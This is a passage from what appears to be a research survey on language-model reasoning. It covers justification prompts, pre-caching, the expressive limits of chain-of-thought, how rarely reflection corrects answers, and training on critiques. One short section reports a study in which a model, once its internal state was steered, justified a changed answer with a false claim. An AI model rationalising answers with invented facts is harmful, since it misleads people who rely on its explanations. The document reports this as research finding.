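Of the three requests, asking for a justification gave the highest score on all three benchmarks and asking for a summary gave the lowest, so the gain probably doesn't come only from asking for more text. But the margins are small. On GPQA, justification led confidence by less than one standard error. Its 3.3-point lead over the summary overstates the benefit, because asking for a summary lowered the score by 1.1 points. On MMLU-Pro, asking for a summary produced more than half the gain that asking for a justification did.

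Asking the model to state its confidence is the closest of the three to checking, since the model has to consider that its answer may be wrong, but it helped less than asking for reasons supporting the answer. All of these scores measure first answers to standalone questions, and none of the benchmarks gives the model an earlier solution to examine. The scores are therefore evidence about forward reasoning under a different instruction.

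### Training on the justification alone

Sin and colleagues also trained the ten open models to justify answers. They used about 3,500 mathematics problems with whole-number answers and gave each model the correct answer, from which it wrote its own justification. The loss covers only the justification. With question q, answer a and justification r,

loss = −log P(r | q, a)

This is ordinary back placement without the loss term −log P(a | q), so the model isn't trained directly to produce the answer. Its answers can improve only if training on the justification changes weights that it also uses to answer.

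The trained models beat direct answering in 82 of the 90 combinations and beat the untrained models with the justification prompt in 66. The average improvement over prompting was 0.8 points. Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 28.73% on AMC 8 and rose from 35.78% to 36.01% on GSM8K. The source of the justifications made a larger difference in at least one case. Mistral-Small-24B scored 45.17% on GPQA after training on its own justifications and 36.40% after training on a stronger model's, slightly below its 37.75% when answering directly.

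In another experiment, researchers trained three models with and without a loss on the answer, three times each. Leaving out the answer loss gave higher averages in all nine comparisons. The untrained models' scores change how this result should be interpreted.

| Model and benchmark | Justification prompt, no training | Loss on answer and justification | Loss on justification only |
|---|---|---|---|
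| Qwen3.5-4B, GPQA | 42.92 | 40.90 | 42.87 |
| Ministral-3-14B, GPQA | 39.78 | 35.51 | 39.68 |
| Ministral-3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 54.57 | 51.43 | 54.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AMC 10 | 33.03 | 32.01 | 33.15 |

Training on both the answer and the justification did worse than prompting alone in all nine comparisons. Training on the justification alone stayed within half a point of prompting, with an average gain of 0.1. In this experiment, then, training on the answers did harm, and there is almost no sign that training on justifications adds to the effect of the prompt. If the trained models still received the justification prompt during the test, the prompt could account for nearly all of their advantage over direct answering.

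### Preparing for text that comes later

Sin and colleagues attribute the gains to the model computing information for later tokens while it processes the current one. A justification that has to follow would then shape the computation of the answer. They cite *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), which tested two reasons why a network's internal state might contain information about later text.

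One possibility is pre-caching, in which the network computes something to help with later tokens even though it is useless for the next one. The other, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later. To tell the two apart, they trained some networks in the ordinary way and others "myopically". In myopic training, errors on later tokens don't adjust the computation at earlier positions, so pre-caching isn't rewarded.

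They first built a task that rewards preparation. The network reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At position n it must output either xₙ or, with probability p, the sum

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network can do this easily by computing one sine at each position in the first layer and adding up the last ten in the second. But sin(10xₙ) doesn't help the network answer at position n itself. With p = 0.3, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the error of 1.26 from always answering zero. The researchers also found the sine values in the ordinary network's first layer, so transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

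Ordinary language gave a different result. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network got about 94% of the benefit of earlier text without pre-caching. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching may matter more in today's much larger models.

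In a multiplication experiment, padding the input with zeros gave the network extra positions at which to compute. Padding helped ordinary networks but hurt myopic ones. The myopic network's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5% as the padding grew. This is good evidence that a model can do useful computation at tokens whose content doesn't matter.

These findings don't transfer easily to *Post-Reasoning*. Wu and colleagues studied how training changes the weights, but an instruction leaves the weights unchanged. They also didn't test whether preparing for later text improves the current token. In their framework, pre-caching uses capacity that could have gone into the current prediction, so preparing a justification might make the answer slightly worse. They estimated that this effect was small in GPT-2, at 0.02. The answer would improve only if the information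 prepared for the justification were also useful for the answer, and then it would be unclear why the model didn't compute that information when asked for the answer alone.

Later work is divided on how far ahead models prepare. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds that in Gemma 2, features that seem to serve later tokens contribute less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that serve the immediate token. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models trained on an artificial grammar prepare mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepare further ahead. Neither result covers a justification dozens or hundreds of tokens long.

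Having to justify an answer may also be a weak constraint, because models can justify almost anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the researchers pushed a model's internal state towards "yes" on a question about sports. The model changed its answer and supported the new one with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve planning, is that the words "and justify your answer" come before the answer and so can affect it directly, as any change of wording can. Perhaps answers given with reasons tend to be more careful in the text models learn from. This explanation would also fit Chiang and Lee's finding that a less restrictive question improved ratings even when ChatGPT explained nothing.

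A sharper test would be to train models on justifications myopically, without passing the training signal from the justification back through the computation at the question and answer. If the answers improved as much as they do with ordinary training, preparation for later tokens could not be the reason.

### What a single pass can't do

Text written after the answer can't give a model more steps in which to find it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions at once, using only results from the layers below. If the model has to answer immediately, the maximum number of steps that each build on the last is therefore the same for a short question and a long one.

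Some problems need longer chains as they grow. Suppose five different cups stand in a row and the question lists n swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions. Carrying out the swaps one at a time takes n steps. Combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on is quicker, taking about log₂ n rounds, or ten for a thousand swaps. Both numbers grow with n while a network's number of layers stays fixed, so a long enough list should need more steps than the layers can carry out in one pass.

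The last step relies on a widely held but unproved conjecture that no method can follow the cups in a fixed number of rounds. In technical terms, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, and the conjecture is that following the cups lies outside this class.

Writing out the steps removes the limit. After each swap, the model writes down the new order of the cups, then makes a fresh pass through all its layers with that order as part of its input. Each pass handles only one more swap, so the model makes n passes for a list of n swaps.

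Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this idea into a general result. If a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve a problem in t(n) steps on inputs of length n, then some transformer can solve it by writing t(n) tokens before its answer:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

In the proof, each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer can reconstruct the contents of the machine's tape at any point from these earlier records. The researchers also proved upper limits, so the number of written steps determines fairly closely what a transformer can do.

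| Tokens written before the answer | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those solvable with memory of about log n |
| About n | At least all those that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

A few written steps hardly help in this theory. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem for which log n steps would make a difference.

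Their results concern what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may never find. The constructions also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. But according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without chain-of-thought inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited chain-of-thought can simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result for networks with limited numerical precision, in which written steps replace the layers that a serial problem would otherwise require.

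The extra steps don't have to be words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing any output. In theory, they can carry out any deterministic computation that chain-of-thought can, with the same number of iterations. So the argument depends on serial computation before the answer, which ordinary transformers get through chain-of-thought.

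An instruction to justify the answer adds a few words to the input but no serial steps before the answer. Training on justifications doesn't add serial steps either, because it leaves the number of layers unchanged. Either could still help a model use its existing layers better, perhaps much better. GSM8K problems take only a handful of steps, so the theory doesn't rule out a deep network solving them in one pass. Llama-3.3-70B's 34% reflects what its weights have learned to do in one pass, and better training might improve it.

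### Answer-first and reasoned accuracy in one model

For Qwen3.5-27B, *Post-Reasoning* includes scores with built-in reasoning switched on, which makes the model write a long chain-of-thought before its visible answer. The last column uses the direct prompt.

| Benchmark | Answer only | Answer, then justification | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.70 | 47.69 | 97.42 |
| AMC 8 | 27.76 | 30.67 | 92.16 |
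| AMC 12 | 20.30 | 20.66 | 82.29 |
| HMMT February | 8.41 | 8.41 | 35.34 |
| GPQA | 49.89 | 62.70 | 77.98 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.00 | 65.87 | 87.07 |

On GSM8K, asking for a justification closes 2% of a 51-point gap. It closes less than 5% of the gap on AMC 8 and none of it on MMLU-Pro. It closes nearly half on GPQA, but that is one of the two doubtful outliers. These results are consistent with the 2022 experiments, in which PaLM, a Google model with 20 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, scored 17.9% on GSM8K with answer-only examples and 56.9% when the examples included worked steps. The Qwen model is much newer, but it still scores below 56.9% when it has to answer first.

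Models now tend to reason through such problems unless told not to. The diffusion model in *Answer First, Reason Later* wrote out reasoning for 96.4% of GSM8K questions when the prompt specified only how the response should end. An improvement over forcing the model to answer immediately is therefore useful mainly when reasoning would be too slow or expensive.

How much accuracy a model loses by answering immediately depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, chain-of-thought raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%. On questions about social situations, the same model scored 89.8% without chain-of-thought and 88.6% with it.

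## How often reflection changes the answer in reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before responding, and these models often reach an answer partway through their chain-of-thought and then keep going. A typical trace (the full text of this reasoning) includes a line such as "so the answer is 42" and, soon after, "wait, let me check". The trace therefore contains forward reasoning up to the first candidate answer and reflective reasoning after it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, compared the first answer with the last to see what the reflection between them achieved.

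### Finding the candidate answers

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and recorded every line that gave an answer to the question, right or wrong. A line counted if it stated the requested quantity or left only a trivial step to reach it. For example, if the answer should be the last three digits of a number and a line gave the number as 7000456, the recorded answer was 456. The text between one candidate answer and the next counted as one reflection.

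Four people checked 426 of these candidates, from 100 traces, and accepted about 94%. They saw only the lines the extractor had picked out, so their check doesn't measure how many candidates the extractor missed. Using a different extractor model or prompt hardly changed where the first candidate appeared.

The traces come from eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks. More than half of these traces are repeated attempts at 60 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition.

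### Confirmatory and corrective reflection

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they left the candidate answer unchanged. Corrective reflections, which turned a wrong answer into a right one, usually made up less than 2%. Depending on the model, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points over the first answer.

The 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a correct answer and so have nothing to correct. *REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a draft before finalising it, and reports that reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong. The corrections were 2.6% of all reflections, but 11.0% of those that started from a wrong draft.

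The next table shows Kang and colleagues' results, averaged over the eight models. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Benchmark | Candidates per trace | First answer correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 5% |
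| AMC | 4.6 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 4.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 5.6 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 42% |

By this measure, reflection appears to help a lot on MATH-500 and hardly at all on AIME 2024. MATH-500 is the easiest of the five benchmarks and the one where the models reflected most often.

Some of the apparent correction may be an artefact of scoring, though. AIME answers are whole numbers, which a program can easily compare, but answers on MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench can be formulas or lists. If the first candidate is incomplete or in an unusual form, and a later line restates it properly, the scoring records a wrong answer followed by a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study, found that checking after the answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, all by changing the format. It fixed none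 of QwQ's wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong.

Kang and colleagues' early-stopping experiment gives another estimate of how much reflection improves accuracy. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one, after which Qwen3-8B wrote its final answer as usual. This reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points. In a second version, another small model predicted from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help, and if it was, reasoning continued to the third candidate. This version reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points.

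The average loss from stopping at the first candidate is close to the 3.5 points that reflection seemed to add for this model, but the individual benchmarks don't match. Reflection had apparently added 7.6 points on Olympiad Bench and 5.2 on MATH-500, yet stopping early lost only 3.3 and 3.0. This fits the suspicion about scoring, since a model can fix the format when it writes out its final answer, without reflecting further. On the two AIME sets, the losses were larger than the apparent gains, at 4.2 and 5.8 points against 0.4 and 2.9. Perhaps the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had reached an answer.

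### Corrections before the first answer

A model can also catch a mistake before it has any candidate answer. Kang and colleagues count this as forward reasoning, although the model is looking back on a partial solution. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined such checks of intermediate results in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They had GPT-5 label every step in traces from four open models, and often a third or more of the steps were reflective. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the strategy.

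About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Up to 15% found a mistake, which is several times the rate of corrections after a candidate answer. Checking therefore seems more useful while the model is still working out the solution, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different labelling methods.

### Measurements on other models

The finding that answers seldom change holds for other models and outside mathematics. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks, including AIME 2026 and two sets of science and general-knowledge questions. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but stated it five to nine times on average. The study excluded traces that reached the length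 limit before a final answer, and the models may have changed their answers most often in those traces.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Its answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% figure is an average across four kinds of task, and it is lowered by one of them, choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. The method also measures the effect of all the reasoning, not just of reflection.

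*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results for reflection. It compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones and excluded cases where both were right. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B went from wrong to right in 7.1% of the remaining cases and from right to wrong in 13.0%. Across five models and two benchmarks, 0.9% to 7.1% went from wrong to right and 13.0% to 21.2% went from right to wrong. Of the cases that began with a wrong solution, 92% to 99% stayed wrong.

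This conflicts with the small net gain in Kang and colleagues' data. The most likely reason is that a wrong later solution doesn't always become the final answer. A model can try a second method, get a different result, notice the disagreement and return to its first answer. Jiang and colleagues would count this as damage to a correct solution, while Kang and colleagues would record no change between the first and final answers.

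When models look at an image again, they are also about as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. In *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026), four models returned to the same picture several times while reasoning. Between consecutive looks, their reports of what they saw changed from correct to wrong in 4.2% of cases and from wrong to correct in 4.0%.

Training for reasoning makes self-correction more common. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds it in about 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models and 3% to 15% of those from comparison models. These figures count every response that contains self-correction, whether or not it leads to a better answer.

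Much less is known about the strongest current models, because the companies behind closed models hide their traces. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) examines three recent open models on hard mathematics. In correct traces, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent 53% of its reasoning on something other than continuing its current approach, against 48% in incorrect ones. The gap was larger for GLM (80% against 67%) and Kimi K2.6 (80% against 41%). Checking and exploring may matter more on problems near the limit of a model's ability, but this evidence comes from a few representative traces and doesn't separate checking from other activities such as planning.

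### Why a model keeps checking a right answer

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, propose that a model forms a quick guess as soon as it reads a question, and reflects more when its reasoning disagrees with the guess. To find the guess, they had models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's traces were 24% longer for the half of the problems where its guesses differed most from its reasoned answer. Only 3.3% of DeepSeek-R1's majority guesses were right, so disagreeing with them doesn't indicate a mistake in the reasoning.

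The researchers then deleted the question from the input once a 14-billion-parameter model had reached its first answer, so it could continue only from its own reasoning. On AIME 2024, the model wrote 53% less text after its first answer, and accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, or one more problem out of 30.

Cheng and colleagues found an internal signal that affects the same decision. They asked the model how confident it was after each proposed answer, then subtracted its average internal state when confidence was low from its average when confidence was high. Adding this difference to the model's internal state, starting at an answer midway through the trace, led to about four fewer proposed answers and 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it made the model reflect more. So some mechanism in the model controls whether it reflects, but these experiments don't show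 whether the reflection itself uses a mechanism separate from ordinary reasoning.

### Training on one candidate answer or six

Training on traces full of reflection works well, which is puzzling if reflection rarely changes an answer. Kang and colleagues studied this by varying the amount of reflection in the training data. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B had written for a large set of mathematics problems, and kept those that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times. They cut each trace after its first candidate answer, after its second, and so on up to its sixth. The model that had written the trace then supplied a final answer from that point. They discarded the examples in which this answer differed from the candidate at the cut, which made up under 0.5% of cases.

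Traces with six candidates are longer, so the researchers used fewer of them to keep each training set at 28 million tokens. The set with traces cut after the first candidate has 6,754 problems, and the set with traces cut after the sixth has 3,405. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set and tested them on the same five benchmarks. The table shows the advantage, in points, of training on six candidates over training on one, averaged over the two models.

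| Source of the traces | Total gain | From better first answers | From later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

When the student was trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, more than 90% of its gain came from first answers. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, first answers accounted for 70% of the gain and later reflection for the other 30%.

As with RefAug's back-placed sections, the text after the first answer must have helped by changing the weights. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated reflection exposes the student to several ways of solving the same problem. The students didn't use more tokens to reach their first answers, but they wrote far more afterwards. With Qwen3-8B's data, they added about 5,600 tokens of reflection per trace, for an average gain of 0.3 points.

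These training traces contain little correction to learn from because the researchers chose traces that repeat the correct answer many times. To address this, Kang and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems. For each problem, they had one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong candidate and another in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets that differ only in the share of problems for which they used the corrective trace. The "fix rate" below is the chance that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong.

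| Share of corrective traces | Llama: fix rate | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: fix rate | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither student improved at fixing its mistakes as the share of corrective traces rose. Qwen's fix rate was lowest when every trace contained a correction.

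One reason may be that a corrective trace also contains the wrong answer, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student to write it too. The correction may be only a few lines in a trace of many thousands of tokens. The experiment therefore shows that mixing in such traces isn't enough, not that correction can't be trained. Some methods train it directly and may do better.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to the cut traces. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

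### Consequences for the distinct-skill claim

Training on more reflective text mostly made the students better at forward reasoning. If looking back on answers were a separate skill learned from such text, the students should have become better at correction. Similarly, most of RefAug's error-correction gains over ordinary training came from solving more problems on the first turn. These results suggest caution in calling training data "reflective", since a text's position and style don't determine which ability it improves.

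Yet the result is a kind of dissociation, because one ability improved while the other hardly changed. It looks like the reverse of the effect of moving RefAug's text to the back, which helped with reflective tasks but barely changed single-question accuracy. But the two results come from different models, data and tests, so they can't together establish a double dissociation.

Training on six candidates may not have produced a dissociation, because the number of points reflection adds depends on how many first answers are wrong. As first answers improve, fewer mistakes remain, and those are probably harder to fix. A student could therefore correct a slightly larger share of its mistakes while reflection adds the same number of points. Kang and colleagues report that share only for the experiment on corrective traces, so we can't check this for the other students.

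A defender of the distinct-skill claim can also object that the students were tested only on new questions, so any mistakes they had to correct were their own, and they weren't told about them. In RefAug's error-correction test, the model is given a wrong answer and told that it is wrong. Students trained on six candidates might do much better on that test than students trained on one, and this would be easy to check.

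The training sets also had equal token totals, so the students trained on six candidates saw half as many problems. The experiment therefore compares more reflection per problem with more problems. This is useful to someone with a fixed training budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding reflection to a given set of problems. If both sets had contained the same problems, the gain in first answers might well have been larger. Correction might have improved more too, though it improved by only 0.3 points here.

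Reflection still has some value once a model has learned it. Stopping Qwen3-8B early lowered its accuracy by 2.9 to 3.8 points, which is enough to matter when accuracy is already about 85%.

### Asking a model to reconsider

Models may be able to correct more of their mistakes than they do unprompted. Chen, Wu and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer, then prompted the model to work out what had caused the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62. They didn't test how many cases a plain second attempt would have fixed. Every case also began with a wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the prompt would make models change correct answers to wrong ones.

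*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that could also detect whether reflection made answers worse. The researchers analysed over a million traces, mostly from small models that they were training with reinforcement learning. The models changed strategy partway through only about 6.3% of the time. On mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 14.4% right when it changed strategy and 32.7% when it didn't. Much of this gap arises because models tend to change strategy on hard problems, but even among attempts at the same problem, those with a change of strategy were about 8 percentage points less accurate.

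They then asked the same Qwen model each question again with an added line telling it to reconsider. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. Over 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The model therefore corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and abandoned about the same share of its right ones. Accuracy rose because twice as many answers were wrong to begin with, so the gain is poor evidence that the model can tell good answers from bad.

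Telling a model that there is a mistake may not help either if it comes late. Jiang and colleagues inserted notes about errors into Qwen3-8B's traces. During the first solution, the model properly fixed 67.1% of the errors. In later solutions, it made a superficial edit and kept the faulty logic 64.2% of the time, and changed nothing 31.1% of the time.

Newer models may monitor themselves better. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2 monitors itself more effectively than DeepSeek-R1, though they didn't repeat the prompting experiment on MiniMax-M2.

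### An open-ended task

Mathematics problems have one right answer, so a model has something definite to check against. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. They asked eight models to produce questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. People tend to say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

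In half of the sessions the models had to invent four new questions, and in the other half they had to find four existing trick questions that weren't already in the test. Three language models marked the results, and a question failed if any of them found a violation. The model being tested then explained each failure and wrote advice for itself. It tried again with the advice in the form of an explanation, keywords or instructions, and once more with no advice. Each tested model completed eight sessions, for a total of 64.

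| Version of the task | Valid at first | Valid after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 28.1% |
| Finding questions | 28.9% | 60.2% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% |

The share of valid questions almost doubled, but the share after reflection includes every question that was valid at first, so any second attempt would raise it. The counts in the paper imply that about 28% of second attempts succeeded, compared with 23% of first attempts. The success rate fell from 17% to about 13% for inventing questions but rose from 29% to about 44% for finding them, so reflection may have helped with finding questions.

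The form of the advice made little difference. Models correctly answered about 35% of the failed questions after explanations, slightly more than after keywords or instructions, and 27% after a plain retry. In six of the eight models, the advantage of explanations was not statistically significant.

The paper's headline figure is that 85.36% of the reflection attempts that failed again (484 of 567) repeated the original kind of failure. A few kinds of failure, such as copying a known question with small changes, were very common, so repeats would often happen by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce 74.69%. The excess of about 11 points is evidence that models get stuck on the same violation, but it is much smaller than the headline figure. The marking is also uncertain, because the language models that did it agreed only moderately with people who re-marked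 a sample.

Five of the eight models were reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weatherhead and colleagues report that these gained 3.6 points from reflection, while the other three gained 11.1. These figures are inconsistent with the overall gain of 21.1 points, which is higher than both. The scores they list for each model give an average gain of 21.6 points for both groups, so there is no good evidence that reasoning models gained less from reflection, and no sign that they gained more, although their training had taught them to write far more of it.

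## Training models to assess, criticise and correct

Student models trained on traces full of reflection gave better first answers but hardly improved at correction. Other researchers have trained models directly on verdicts, critiques and corrections, then tested them on new problems. Training on either judging or solving should improve both if they are one skill, but only the trained task if they are separate. The benefit could also transfer in only one direction.

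Differences in difficulty can make these patterns harder to see, because people often assume that checking is easier than producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares checking to recognition in human memory, and producing to recall. In its experiments with invented facts, models were better at checking than at producing, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data.

### Transfer in both directions

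*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning, at three model sizes. In solving training, the model writes eight responses to each question, and a program rewards the correct ones. In judging training, the model answers the questions, a program labels each answer right or wrong, and the model is then rewarded for judging its own answers correctly. Half of the answers in each batch are right, so a model that approves every answer is correct only half the time. Both methods used 1,000 training steps and the same mathematics questions.

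The table gives average solving accuracy on six mathematics tests and the accuracy of verdicts on another model's solutions.

| Model | Solving, after solving training | Solving, after judging training | Judging, untrained | Judging, after solving training | Judging, after judging training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
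| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The results for the two smaller models fit one-way transfer, from judging to solving. Training on judging made them at least as good at solving as training on solving did, while training on solving left the 1.5B model's judging unchanged and made the 3B model's worse. The 7B model's results look more like one shared skill, because training on solving improved its judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training on judging did. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not improve judging, but it did in the 7B model, their largest.

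Solving training may also have helped the models only a little, in which case matching it would not show much. The comparison has no solving scores for the untrained models, but *ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the untrained 1.5B and 3B versions on the same six tests and reported averages of 18.1 and 26.3. Compared with those averages, solving training added only about 2 points and judging training 3 to 4. These estimates are rough because the two studies may differ in prompts and grading.

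The benefit may carry over because learning to judge also gives the model practice at forward reasoning. In the paper's notation, the input for judging contains the question and the final answer but not the reasoning that led to it. If that is the full input, the model can't look for a faulty step and has to solve the problem itself, then compare the answers.

Another experiment gives better evidence of a separate ability. GPT-4.1 rewrote partial solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained to judge solutions reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve problems did only marginally better. Since the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy on ordinary questions, this is the same type of dissociation as RefAug's.

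Alternating between solving and judging training raised average solving accuracy to 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 for the three model sizes, 0.9 to 2.5 points more than solving training alone. Combining both objectives in every step worked less well, and for the 7B model it did worse than solving training alone. For the 3B model, alternating was no better than judging training alone.

### Learning to solve from critiques

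A critique contains more than a verdict. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection of web material that is mostly mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 44% of the answers wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter base models on the critiques. With question q, supplied answer a and critique c,

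loss = −log P(c | q, a)

so the models never practise writing a solution to a bare question. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate the original answers, the answers GPT-4o had approved, or new answers by GPT-4o. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Untrained | Best imitation training | Critique training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
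| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Critique training beat the best imitation training by 3.5 to 10.4 points. Critique length explains little of this gain, because critiques about as long as ordinary solutions still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 55.2. The critic's quality matters more. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the average fell to 52.0, only 1.6 points above training to imitate GPT-4o's answers.

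Some of critique training's advantage comes from avoiding the harm done by imitation training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4 on GSM8K before this training. All three kinds of imitation training lowered the score, to 77.4 at best, while critique training raised it to 88.8. Avoiding harm therefore accounts for about 8 of the 11 points between critique training and the best imitation training. But critique training also raised the model's average over all six tests by 11.2 points from its starting score, which avoiding harm can't explain.

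The result is evidence that training a model to criticise solutions also helps it solve problems. But a general skill of reflection may not be responsible, because the critiques also contain ordinary mathematics. In one example, GPT-4o checks the roots of a quadratic by working through the formula again, but it also approves a wrong result. The researchers found inaccuracies in about 20% of the 50 critiques they inspected by hand.

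*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that already reason at length. Each model answered mathematics problems and then criticised its answers. The researchers kept the critiques that reached the known correct result and trained the model on them. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of the models' own correct solutions. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA.

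| Model | Before | Trained on own solutions | Trained on own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

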